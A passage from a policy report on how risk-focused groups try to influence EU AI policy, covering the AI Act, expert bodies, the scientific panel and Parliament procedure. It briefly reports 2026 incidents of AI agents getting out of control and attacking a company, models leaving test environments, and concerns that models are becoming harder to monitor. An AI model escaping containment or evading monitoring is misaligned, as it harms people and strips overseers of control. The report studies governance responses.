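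None of these studies can rule out that officials already agreed with the lobbyists who "won", but an experiment can. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports one of the best, which involved 2,150 municipalities in Brazil. Researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to start sending the letters. So research can change decisions, at least when the policy is cheap, other places have tried it and one person can order it, none of which is true of a rule to prevent AI catastrophe.

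### How a warning sounds to an official

Many policymakers expect governments to act only after a disaster. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams conducted interviews between late 2019 and 2020 with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. They included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from companies and non-profits. Nathan and Hyams found the interviewees through their own contacts and don't claim they are typical.

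In late 2019, months before the Covid-19 pandemic, one government adviser predicted that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had happened, just as the United States changed its approach to homeland security after the attacks of September 2001. A British research official interviewed early in the pandemic agreed that they would have answered a question about future threats differently a year earlier. The official then quickly turned from the threats to practical lessons about managing the response. Nathan and Hyams saw the same shift in several interviews, where officials asked about possible dangers soon began talking about what they could achieve by extending their existing work.

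The interviewees also disagreed about vocabulary. One thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that within three to five years he could tell a general that he worked on existential risk without seeming like a doomsday prepper. A health expert pointed out that when a ministry asks for money for "preparedness", the treasury will want to know what the word means and what the return on the investment is. An interviewee at the Commission said that foresight exercises bring out the value judgements in technical choices, which can get senior politicians to make decisions they would otherwise leave to specialists.

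With these findings in mind, it is possible to compare the main forms in which a risk-focused group can put its case.

| Form of input | What an official can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Draft legal text | Paste it into an amendment or a compromise text | Useless without someone who can table it and already half agrees |
| Technical briefing | Fill a gap in his or her own knowledge | Developers know more about their models than outsiders do |
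| Forecast or probability | Judge how much attention a risk deserves | Rivals can offer a different number, and nobody can check either |
| Open letter | Show that eminent people, or many people, are worried | Often leaves open what the official should do |
| Real incident | Stop arguing about whether such a thing can happen | Draws attention to the harm that occurred, which may not be the one the group fears |

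The best example of draft text influencing policy comes from the United States. An interviewee told Nathan and Hyams that he had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that a catastrophic risk deserved attention. He then helped the aide change a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to ethics research as a result. He said the member of Congress didn't really care about the subject. His account is unusual because it traces an argument through to a budget, but he is also claiming credit for the result.

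Open letters can reach the EU's most senior officials. In her annual speech to Parliament in September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen read out a one-sentence statement by AI scientists and executives that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement had been public since May, and Parliament had voted on its version of the AI Act in June. The speech shows that the statement got von der Leyen's attention, but not that it changed the law.

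### From "existential" to "systemic"

The AI Act addresses the fear behind that statement as "systemic risk", a term already familiar in Brussels. Bank supervisors used it for failures that spread through the financial system, and the Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to assess systemic risks such as damage to elections. Officials could therefore have chosen the term for AI without advice from risk-focused groups.

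The change of wording helps anyone who wants regulation. An official doesn't need an opinion on human extinction to ask a company how it stops its model from helping with a cyberattack. The official can also check whether the company ran the tests it promised without the two agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. A duty worded this way can also survive a change of political mood better than one openly based on a belief about human extinction.

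But "systemic" covers harms of very different sizes. An authority with few staff may concentrate on those that are easiest to measure, and loss of control is among the hardest. Politicians can also use the word to answer a question about extinction without saying whether they believe in it. In September 2026, when Politico asked EU politicians about a warning that AI might kill everyone, they replied that the AI Act already covered such risks, according to a summary by the Romanian outlet Digi24. Michael McNamara, an Irish Member who co-leads Parliament's monitoring group on AI, said that the EU had already legislated for exactly this scenario. The Act does require companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model, but it can't ensure that they have the technical knowledge to reduce it enough.

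### Incidents and arguments in 2026

The events of 2026 showed how EU officials respond to incidents and to arguments. They began with Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that quickly found thousands of security flaws in software. Anthropic briefed the Commission on the model's capabilities. By early May the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, wanted European companies to be able to test their defences against it (The Star, *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws*, 2026). A week later the EU still had no access. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected companies, most of them American, and to government agencies, while OpenAI had just shared its own most advanced cybersecurity model with the EU authorities (Schaefer, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, 2026).

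Parliament debated Mythos on 19 May. According to the Croatian outlet tportal, speakers worried about criminals and hostile states obtaining such models and about Europe's dependence on foreign technology; its account does not mention loss of control. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, promised to try to get the AI Act and two cybersecurity laws applied as soon as possible. In June the US government made Anthropic block its newest models for anyone who was not a US citizen. The Commission responded that such measures must not be discriminatory and called for more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Members of Parliament also questioned Anthropic in committee. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that they had asked for its head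 of public policy and that some were annoyed when the company sent someone else.

The most alarming model of the spring produced an argument about who could use it, which would have disappointed anyone who hoped it would focus attention on AI escaping human control. The alarm also didn't stop the EU from loosening other AI rules. On 7 May, negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The delay is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because the postponed rules concern uses of AI in areas such as safety and fundamental rights, and the duties on the most capable models are separate.

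In May Virkkunen had talked about malicious users. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's technology got out of control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 25 August she told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considered losing control of AI one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026). She also mentioned that some models had recently left their test environments and caused harm (Şeker, 2026, *AB, yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkmasını ciddi güvenlik riski görüyor*). This is the clearest sign in 2026 that an incident changed how a senior EU official described the danger, although the AI Act had covered loss of control since 2024 and she might well have said the same if asked earlier. Her remedy was the existing law and international cooperation.

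Two weeks later, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). No incident accompanied his warning, and the reaction in Brussels was calm. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, summarising the same Politico article as Digi24, detected some gloating there, since technology enthusiasts had mocked the EU for years for regulating too early. Members of Parliament scheduled a debate on the extinction warning for 30 September, but as part of a regular check on how the Commission was applying the AI Act. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's two rapporteurs, said that Europe now had to enforce its rules on systemic risk in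 full.

Coxon's post appeared while people were still discussing the Hugging Face attack, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate. Officials answered both by pointing to the same law, as Nathan and Hyams's interviews would lead one to expect. Coxon had also supplied neither a new fact about a particular model nor a legal text, so officials could do little except restate their position. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that incidents move officials and arguments don't.

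On 14 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had sent its first requests for information under the AI Act, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. He also said the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to the majority of the most advanced models and was testing them. The AI Office had also hired outside researchers to help with supervision, including METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had called in after the Hugging Face attack.

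The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only in August, so the requests may have gone out on schedule, regardless of the summer's incidents. The access to models is stronger evidence that the incidents mattered, given the situation in May. But the companies and the US government had a large say in who could use which models, and OpenAI had shared its cybersecurity model with the EU well before the July attack. To show that an incident made the difference, one would need to find an unplanned step by the Commission, such as hiring more inspectors or opening an investigation early.

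The Commission didn't change its position on new rules. On 9 October Virkkunen said the existing ones were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In November the heads of government met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. They heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral. Von der Leyen's announcements afterwards were mostly about investment, including around €30 billion for seven very large computing centres, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reported. The leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027.

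EU ministers discussed AI safety on 1 December, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of advanced AI and the company reported theoretical flaws in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, based on a Politico report, quotes ministers who were less united than its headline suggests. Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate an international agreement, and his government had already proposed putting external evaluators inside laboratories developing advanced models. France's minister said that Europe should help shape safety frameworks, and Estonia's wanted a global understanding of the risks, including propaganda and autonomous weapons. Poland's representative asked for investment and an automated response to cyberthreats, while Germany's minister said that Europe needed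 to catch up with the leading developers. The article mentions no decision, negotiating mandate or money for a global agreement.

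## Do consultations and expert bodies give outsiders real influence?

Outsiders can advise the Commission through formal channels as well as by asking for meetings. These channels differ in who can take part and whether officials have to respond.

| Channel | Who takes part | Who chooses them | What the Commission must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for evidence and public consultations | Anyone | Nobody | Publish and summarise the responses |
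| Commission expert groups | Specialists, organisations or national officials | Commission | Nothing in particular |
| Scientific Advice Mechanism | Up to seven chief scientific advisers, helped by Europe's academies | Commission | Nothing in particular |
| European standards committee on AI | Delegates of national standards bodies | National standards bodies | Assess each standard before giving it legal effect |
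| AI Act advisory forum | 174 appointed members and five permanent ones | Commission | Nothing in particular |
| AI Act scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Commission | Decide what to do about a formal alert |

### What happens to a consultation response

Early in its work on a law, the Commission usually publishes a call for evidence, which describes the problem and possible solutions and stays open for four weeks. For major initiatives it also runs a public consultation, normally for 12 weeks, with a questionnaire. Once it has adopted a proposal, it invites comments again and passes a summary of them to Parliament and the Council. Officials have to report what people told them, but they don't have to reply to any respondent. A European citizens' initiative does oblige the Commission to answer formally, but it needs a million signatures.

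The largest consultation on the AI Act ran from February to June 2020 and closed about ten months before there was a draft law. The European Commission asked about support for AI, options for regulating it, and safety and liability. It received 1,215 survey responses, 84% of them from EU countries, according to its final report (2021). AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) gives a total of more than 1,250, which includes position papers sent without a questionnaire. Individuals sent 406 of the survey responses, companies and business associations 352, civil society organisations and trade unions 160, academic institutions 152 and public authorities 73. The other 72 fitted none of these categories.

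At least three of the 1,215 responses came from risk-focused organisations: GovAI, The Future Society and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University. So few responses would carry almost no weight if officials simply counted them, so these groups could have influence only if officials read their arguments.

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed the responses statistically. It excluded private citizens, respondents outside the EU and anyone who had not given an identity, leaving 505 respondents. It gave each of them two scores from 1 to 5. The first averaged six answers about the importance of various worries about AI, and the second averaged six answers about the importance of various mandatory requirements. The table shows the paper's estimates for each type of respondent.

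| Type of respondent | Number in sample | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental and consumer organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were the least worried, and the gap between them and other groups was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. But even businesses rated mandatory requirements above "important" on average, so an official who wanted to regulate could point to support from every group. That support was probably weaker than it looked, because it is easy to call requirements "important" before anyone has written them. Tallberg and colleagues note that about 150 executives signed an open letter calling for laxer regulation in June 2023, after Parliament had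 adopted its version of the Act.

The six worries on the questionnaire were about safety, fundamental rights, discrimination, unexplainable decisions, compensation for harm and inaccuracy. None covered catastrophe or loss of control of AI. A respondent who feared those things had to say so in a comment box or an attachment, which would not count towards the Commission's percentages. The British groups are also missing from the 505, since the United Kingdom had left the EU by then. The study therefore shows what European organisations wanted from AI regulation in general, but it can't show how much support the concerns of risk-focused groups had, or whether any response changed the draft.

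The Commission invited comments on the finished proposal in 2021 and received about 300. The Future of Life Institute sent comments, and its main requests can be checked against the law.

| Request | Proposal of April 2021 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate general-purpose AI | No specific rules | Duties for general-purpose models, with more for those that carry systemic risk |
| Ban all manipulative techniques, not only subliminal ones | Banned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups | Also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm |
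| Ban manipulation that harms society | Counted only physical or psychological harm to a person | Counts significant harm to people or groups, but not harm to society as such |

The institute got most of what it wanted on the first two points and little on the third. By preference attainment, this is a very good result for a think tank, but it is poor evidence of influence, because consumer organisations also wanted a wider ban on manipulation and ChatGPT came out while Parliament was still working on its position. The Commission had already adopted its draft when the comments arrived, so any difference the institute's arguments made was in Parliament and the Council. Its staff were lobbying there anyway, and the written submission mainly gave them a document to hand over.

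### Ethicists against ethicists

A small organisation has a much better chance of influencing policy through an expert group than through a consultation, because it is one of about 50 members rather than one of 1,200 respondents. In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which was to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies. Its members included Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and later co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre, and Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who took long-term risks seriously.

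Industry had far more seats. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, or 26 with their lobby associations, half the group. Only four members were ethics experts, and ten came from consumer protection and civil rights organisations. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told the journalists that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by its own AI expert, by the lobby association Digitaleurope and by the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, so the public could not check for conflicts of interest.

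Metzinger and others drafted a section on long-term risks, warning that AI systems might one day become intelligent enough to act independently, or might develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger granted this was very unlikely but thought nobody should ignore it. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes about existential risk, also worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines. Häggström (2019) admitted in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that none of their text reached the final version.

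Klöver and Fanta report that only a footnote remained. It lists superintelligence and artificial consciousness as possible long-term risks and notes that many members considered them unrealistic. Their account slightly overstates how much was cut, because the published guidelines also include a short paragraph recommending regular reassessment of long-term concerns, given how large their impact could be. But that paragraph doesn't name the dangers or recommend any action on them in the meantime.

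Industry was the main opponent in a separate dispute over "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose some. After several workshops, they produced a list that included autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI that hides what it is. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pushed to delete both "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the whole document. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, as the person who got "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the published story comes almost entirely from the losing side, but neither phrase appears in the guidelines, which supports that side's account.

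In slides for an event at the European Parliament in March 2019, before the guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) called them "strongly industry-dominated" and objected that some situations have no ethically acceptable trade-off. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines as a compromise he was not proud of, but also as the best text on the subject in the world.

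The group's advice had more effect than its critics expected. In June 2019 it recommended risk-based governance of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. After the Commission published its ideas for regulation the following February, two ethicists from the group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. But the 2021 draft law sorted AI systems by risk, and the Commission said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines. Officials rarely say where they got an idea, so this is unusually good evidence of influence.

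Much of Metzinger's list also reappeared in the Act, which bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Autonomous weapons were left out because the Act exempts military AI. Digital rights groups had campaigned for these rules for years, so the expert group can't take all the credit. The 2021 draft contained nothing comparable on long-term risks. Tallinn and Metzinger had better access than most lobbyists, but they could not persuade industry, or even the other ethicists, that long-term risks belonged in the guidelines.

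### Advice on dimming the sun

The Scientific Advice Mechanism is more independent, but outsiders have less control over what it discusses. The Commission appoints the mechanism's chief scientific advisers and asks them a question. A consortium of European academies reviews the evidence, and the advisers use the review to write a formal opinion. A think tank can send in papers, and one of its researchers might be invited to a workshop, but the think tank can't put a question to the advisers.

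In 2023 the Commission asked for advice on solar radiation modification, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles sprayed high in the atmosphere. The technique interests people who worry about catastrophes because it might limit extreme warming, but also because it might disrupt rainfall or cause conflicts between countries, and temperatures could jump if someone suddenly stopped using it.

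The advisers replied in December 2024. They recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using the technique to offset warming, and international negotiations in which the EU would argue against its use for the foreseeable future. They accepted responsible research and proposed reviewing the evidence every five to ten years.

An opinion like this gives officials a position they can defend as the view of independent scientists. A commissioner who wanted to fund deployment would now have to explain why she disagreed. But the opinion didn't create a moratorium. A binding one would need legislation, and even that would not stop a government outside Europe from acting alone. The opinion recommended a ban on using the technique but allowed research to continue, so both opponents of the technique and supporters of research could tell their donors that the scientists had listened to them.

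The Commission has a separate group of ethics advisers, who can take up a subject on their own initiative. They published advice on governing AI for safety, security and human agency in November 2026, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. A risk-focused group that wants to raise a new subject therefore has a better chance with the ethics advisers than with the scientists.

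### The engineers who fill in the details

The AI Act requires companies to manage risks and test for accuracy, but it leaves the technical details to standards. A committee called JTC 21, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, writes most of them. If the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that companies following it comply with the matching requirements. Companies don't have to use the standards, but most will, because proving compliance another way is more expensive and less certain.

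An outsider normally has to join a national standards body, often for a fee, and persuade it to send them to the committee. The national bodies also cast the votes. The EU pays a few organisations to represent consumers, workers, small companies and the environment, but they cannot vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten came from civil society.

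SaferAI and Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, who was one of Belgium's delegates, have taken part in this standards work. Small groups benefit because the text often depends on the few people willing to draft it and sit through years of meetings. But the standards are for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, and most risk-focused groups worry more about the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of those models rely instead on the Code of Practice, which had its own working groups. The standards are also late, which was one of the reasons the EU gave for postponing the high-risk rules.

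### The advisory forum

The AI Act set up two advisory bodies. One, the advisory forum, is meant to represent everyone with a stake in the law. The Commission appoints its members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 67*. It chose 174 from more than 700 applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. The three European standards bodies and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats.

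The AI Act Advisory Forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later civil society groups were still asking who had been selected, in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The Commission announced the members in June 2026. Only 36 of the 174, about a fifth, represent registered non-profits, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* from ECNL, which defends the legal rights of such organisations. The non-commercial share may be higher, since universities are also non-commercial, but non-profit campaigners are clearly in the minority.

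At its second meeting, in November, the AI Act Advisory Forum elected two chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial members. It also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). The forum must publish an annual report (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026), but nobody has to act on it. Because so many of its members are on opposing sides, the forum will probably struggle to agree on anything specific enough to change a decision.

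### Can the scientific panel set off an alarm?

The scientific panel is smaller and has more formal powers. The Commission advertised for members in June 2025 and appointed 60 a year later for two-year terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, and it requires the Commission to publish their declarations of interest. At least four-fifths of members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein.

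The panel's members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and worked on its 2020 consultation response. Moës has run The Future Society. The panel also includes Markus Anderljung of GovAI, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has publicly warned about extinction, and several people who have worked at organisations that test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the panel's members are current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

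People with these concerns had a couple of seats in the group of 2018, and they now lead the panel. Lobbying need not be the reason, since the Commission wanted experts in evaluating models, misuse and emerging systemic risks, and people who worry about extreme risks are unusually common among those who study these subjects. The rule on independence from AI providers also kept out the companies' own specialists, but it doesn't require independence from advocacy groups. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reported that The Future Society and two other groups called in November 2026 for full enforcement of the rules on advanced AI, including fines and removing models from the market. The panel may have to advise on those measures.

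The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or should count as having systemic risk. Members can prepare one without being asked. At least half the members plus one (31 of 60) must vote for it, and the AI Office then has two weeks to process it, although the deadline is paused if the office asks for more information. The AI Office can demand documents, test the model or order the company to reduce the risk. It can also close the alert without acting. The panel cannot appeal, and the rules don't require the AI Office to publish its reasons, though an official who dismissed a warning from 31 prominent scientists would look very bad if something then went wrong.

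The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company. One-third of the members must support the request, and the panel must show that it can't do a particular task without the information. The AI Office can still refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the experts assigned to the task see the documents.

By late November 2026 the Commission had not reported any qualified alert, despite the summer's incidents. An alert may have seemed pointless because the AI Office already knew about the incidents. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, covering security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Alerts would be more useful for a danger that officials had missed or preferred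 to ignore.

The panel did get a less formal role. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting on loss of control, AI that speeds up its own development, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Panel members then contributed questions to new requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, state whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed. Uuk noted that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, one of the subjects of the October meeting.

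This is better evidence than a list of meetings because it connects the experts' advice to a later Commission action that had legal force. But the Commission had called the meeting and chosen the subjects, and any competent investigator would have asked how often the models had escaped. The question about monitoring is more specialised, so it is more likely to have come from the panel, but the Commission hasn't published which questions the panel's members wrote.

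## What can be achieved through Members of the European Parliament?

A Member of the European Parliament can put wording to a vote, while advisers can only recommend it to the Commission. Most of Parliament's 720 Members follow their political group's advice on any one law, so an outsider has to reach the few who negotiate the text and their staff.

### Who controls the text

The political groups divide proposed laws among themselves, and the group that gets a proposal picks its rapporteur. The rapporteur needs a majority in committee, which no group has on its own. A shadow rapporteur can therefore demand a lot if their group's votes are needed for that majority, but may get very little if their group will vote against the proposal anyway.

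Unelected staff do much of the drafting. Members' assistants read the emails, meet lobbyists and often write the amendments. Each political group employs advisers who follow one committee for years and recommend how to vote. The committee's secretariat, whose permanent officials are supposed to be neutral, advises the rapporteur on law and procedure and often suggests compromise wording. A think tank with two staff will usually find it easier to meet an assistant than a Member, and the assistant may be more grateful for a usable paragraph.

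An experienced lobbyist sends that paragraph in Parliament's format, with the Commission's text in one column, the new wording in the other and a short justification underneath. Any member of the committee can table it. The rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs then merge the amendments on each subject into a compromise, and if the committee adopts it, the amendments it covers are dropped automatically. An outsider's wording therefore survives mainly by being included in a compromise. Wording left out is hard to restore later, because in the full Parliament only the committee, a political group or at least 36 Members can propose changes.

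The 2026 revision of the AI Act shows how this works for an ordinary lobby group. The Commission proposed the revision in November 2025 (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Parliament's two rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara. Their draft contained only the points they agreed on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, and several shadow rapporteurs then published their own amendments.

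The European sporting goods federation had already given both rapporteurs a position paper and an amendment. It wanted one start date for all the high-risk rules and an end to the Commission's plan to make the date depend on whether standards were ready. The European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* reported that the federation had not got its single date but had got the legal certainty it asked for. Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament* records that the committees approved the text by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The eventual deal set two fixed dates. The federation clearly had access, but almost every company covered by the law would have preferred a fixed date, so its success is weak evidence of its influence.

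Parliament requires some disclosure. Members publish their meetings with lobbyists, and rapporteurs are supposed to list the people and organisations that gave them input. The draft report *Institutional aspects of the Report on the future of European Competitiveness* (Benifei, 2025) has an annex for this purpose. Such a list is useful evidence of access, but it doesn't show who influenced which sentences, and it omits input that came through a shadow rapporteur or an assistant.

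Which committee handles a law also matters. AI has no standing committee of its own, so the committees for the internal market and civil liberties shared both the AI Act and its revision. *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026) argues for a dedicated committee on AI and robotics, citing safety but also Europe's slowness to commercialise its research. The Conference is the body in which the leaders of the political groups meet. A dedicated committee would give risk-focused groups a stable set of Members and staff to work with, though those Members might well have joined to promote the industry.

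### What intergroups are good for

An intergroup is a registered but unofficial group of Members interested in one theme. According to the European Parliament, it must include Members from at least three political groups, and the leaders of the political groups agree on the list of intergroups at the start of each five-year term. An intergroup can't speak for Parliament, use its logo or table amendments, although its members can table amendments in their own names.

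Parliament recognised 28 intergroups for the 2024 to 2029 term, on subjects including cancer, the police, disability, hunting and wine. None is devoted to AI or future generations. The nearest are those on demography, on children's rights, and on resilience, disaster management and civil protection. *New European Parliament intergroups* (Fortuna and Iraola Iribarren, 2024) lists the disaster management intergroup as new. According to Agence Europe's *List of European Parliament intergroups finally completed*, the previous term had an intergroup called "Artificial intelligence and digital". It dropped off the list as the AI Act was starting to apply.

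Getting an intergroup onto the list takes a lot of work. Campaigners for an intergroup on democracy went to every plenary session in Strasbourg for two months and won the support of 108 Members, or 15% of Parliament, but failed. In The ECI Campaign's *A platform on the future of democracy in the European Parliament*, they complained that each political group had its own method of choosing and voted in secret, and were puzzled that wine had made the list when democracy had not. Forty organisations were more successful with ENAR's *Re-establish the Anti-racism and Diversity Intergroup of the European Parliament* (2024), but they were defending an intergroup that already existed.

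Outside organisations often run intergroups' secretariats. Eurogroup for Animals, a federation of animal protection groups, runs the one for the animal welfare intergroup, and an association of coastal regions runs the one for the intergroup on seas and islands. Whoever runs the secretariat helps choose the speakers and subjects, and has a regular reason to contact Members. Parliament's safeguards are modest. Lobbyists must be on the Transparency Register to take part in intergroup events on Parliament's premises, and every intergroup must publish an annual declaration of the money, staff and other help it receives.

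Political scientists have paid more attention to what intergroups do for Members than to whether they change laws. In *Bridging the Information Gap* (2013), Nils Ringe, Jennifer Victor and Christopher Carman compared intergroups with the caucuses of the US Congress. They argued that both connect legislators from different parties or committees who would otherwise rarely meet, and that information travels along these connections. Much of that information comes from outside groups. This gives lobbyists a good reason to want an intergroup, but the argument is about access and information, not about changing laws.

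Members who fail to get an intergroup recognised can still meet as an unofficial grouping. Parliament keeps no record of who belongs to these groupings, though Members must declare any outside support. Members told the democracy campaigners that recognition made minimal difference as long as several parties took part. If so, the lack of an intergroup on AI or future generations matters less than it seems, and a risk-focused group could set up an informal one for the cost of part of a salary.

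### The British precedent

Risk-focused researchers had already tried something similar in the UK Parliament. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations began in October 2017 with support from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its stated aim is to combat short-termism, and it lists catastrophic and existential risks, climate change and public health among the subjects that politicians neglect.

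The group organises talks and round tables, brings academics and industry together with parliamentarians, and prepares briefings on catastrophic risks. It also supported a campaign by Lord Bird, founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*, for politicians to sign a pledge to future generations. These activities are good evidence that the group has access to politicians, but there is much less evidence of its effects. Lord Bird's bill for a UK-wide version of Wales's 2015 act, which created a commissioner for future generations, never became law.

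The most plausible result is a House of Lords inquiry that reported in 2021 on how the government should prepare for extreme risks. Lord Rees, an astronomer who co-founded the Cambridge centre, sat on the committee. But the inquiry took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Lords had reason enough to take up the subject without a lobby group, and Rees had written about such risks long before the parliamentary group existed.

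This kind of work is also easier in London. Peers can sit for decades, so a group can spend years getting them interested. In Brussels, elections replace many Members every five years, and the intergroups then have to apply again.

### The campaign for a future generations commissioner

The main European campaign for future generations, the Future Generations Initiative, had a different origin. The Jesuit European Social Centre and The Good Lobby, a non-profit that helps citizens and charities to lobby, coordinated the coalition. Its supporters included climate and youth organisations. In its manifesto, the coalition asked for three things.

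- A Commissioner for Future Generations, with the rank of vice-president, who could intervene in any law that affected future people. Politicians and officials, including those of national governments, would have a legal duty to answer the commissioner's questions.
- A test of every EU proposal for its effect on future generations. The Commission would write the test into its Better Regulation Guidelines, which govern how officials prepare laws, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board would pay special attention to long-term effects.
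- A joint declaration by Parliament, the Council and the Commission on the rights of future generations. The coalition wanted Members to form an intergroup to start work on it.

On 4 June 2024, two days before the European elections began, eight Members published these demands in the Future Generations Initiative's *Joint letter to the Members of the European Council*. They asked the heads of government to make future generations a priority for the next five years. Four were Greens, two were from the centre-right European People's Party, one was a liberal and one was a Socialist. A ninth Member, Lídia Pereira of the European People's Party, added her support later.

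The spread of parties was more impressive than the number of signatures, which came to about 1% of Parliament. But the signatories' agreement was limited. Cater (2024), in *MEPs call for a Commissioner for Future Generations*, reports that one signatory, Peter Liese, wanted the EU to withdraw its law on restoring nature, while another, Saskia Bricmont, considered the law essential. Both could sign because supporting a commissioner for future generations did not commit them to a position on that law.

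Six weeks later Ursula von der Leyen asked Parliament for a second term as Commission president. Just before the vote, she presented a programme that promised, for the first time, a commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness. Members had unusual power over her at that point, and most of her majority came from the four political groups whose Members had signed the letter. The timing therefore fits the campaign's account well.

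Von der Leyen may also have had other reasons for including the post. She had spoken in favour of solidarity between generations before, and the United Nations was preparing a Declaration on Future Generations for that September. EU governments had been agreeing positions on the subject since 2022, according to *Inter-generational fairness*, a paper from ESPAS, the EU institutions' joint foresight network. The campaign may have been decisive, but none of this shows that she would have left the post out without it.

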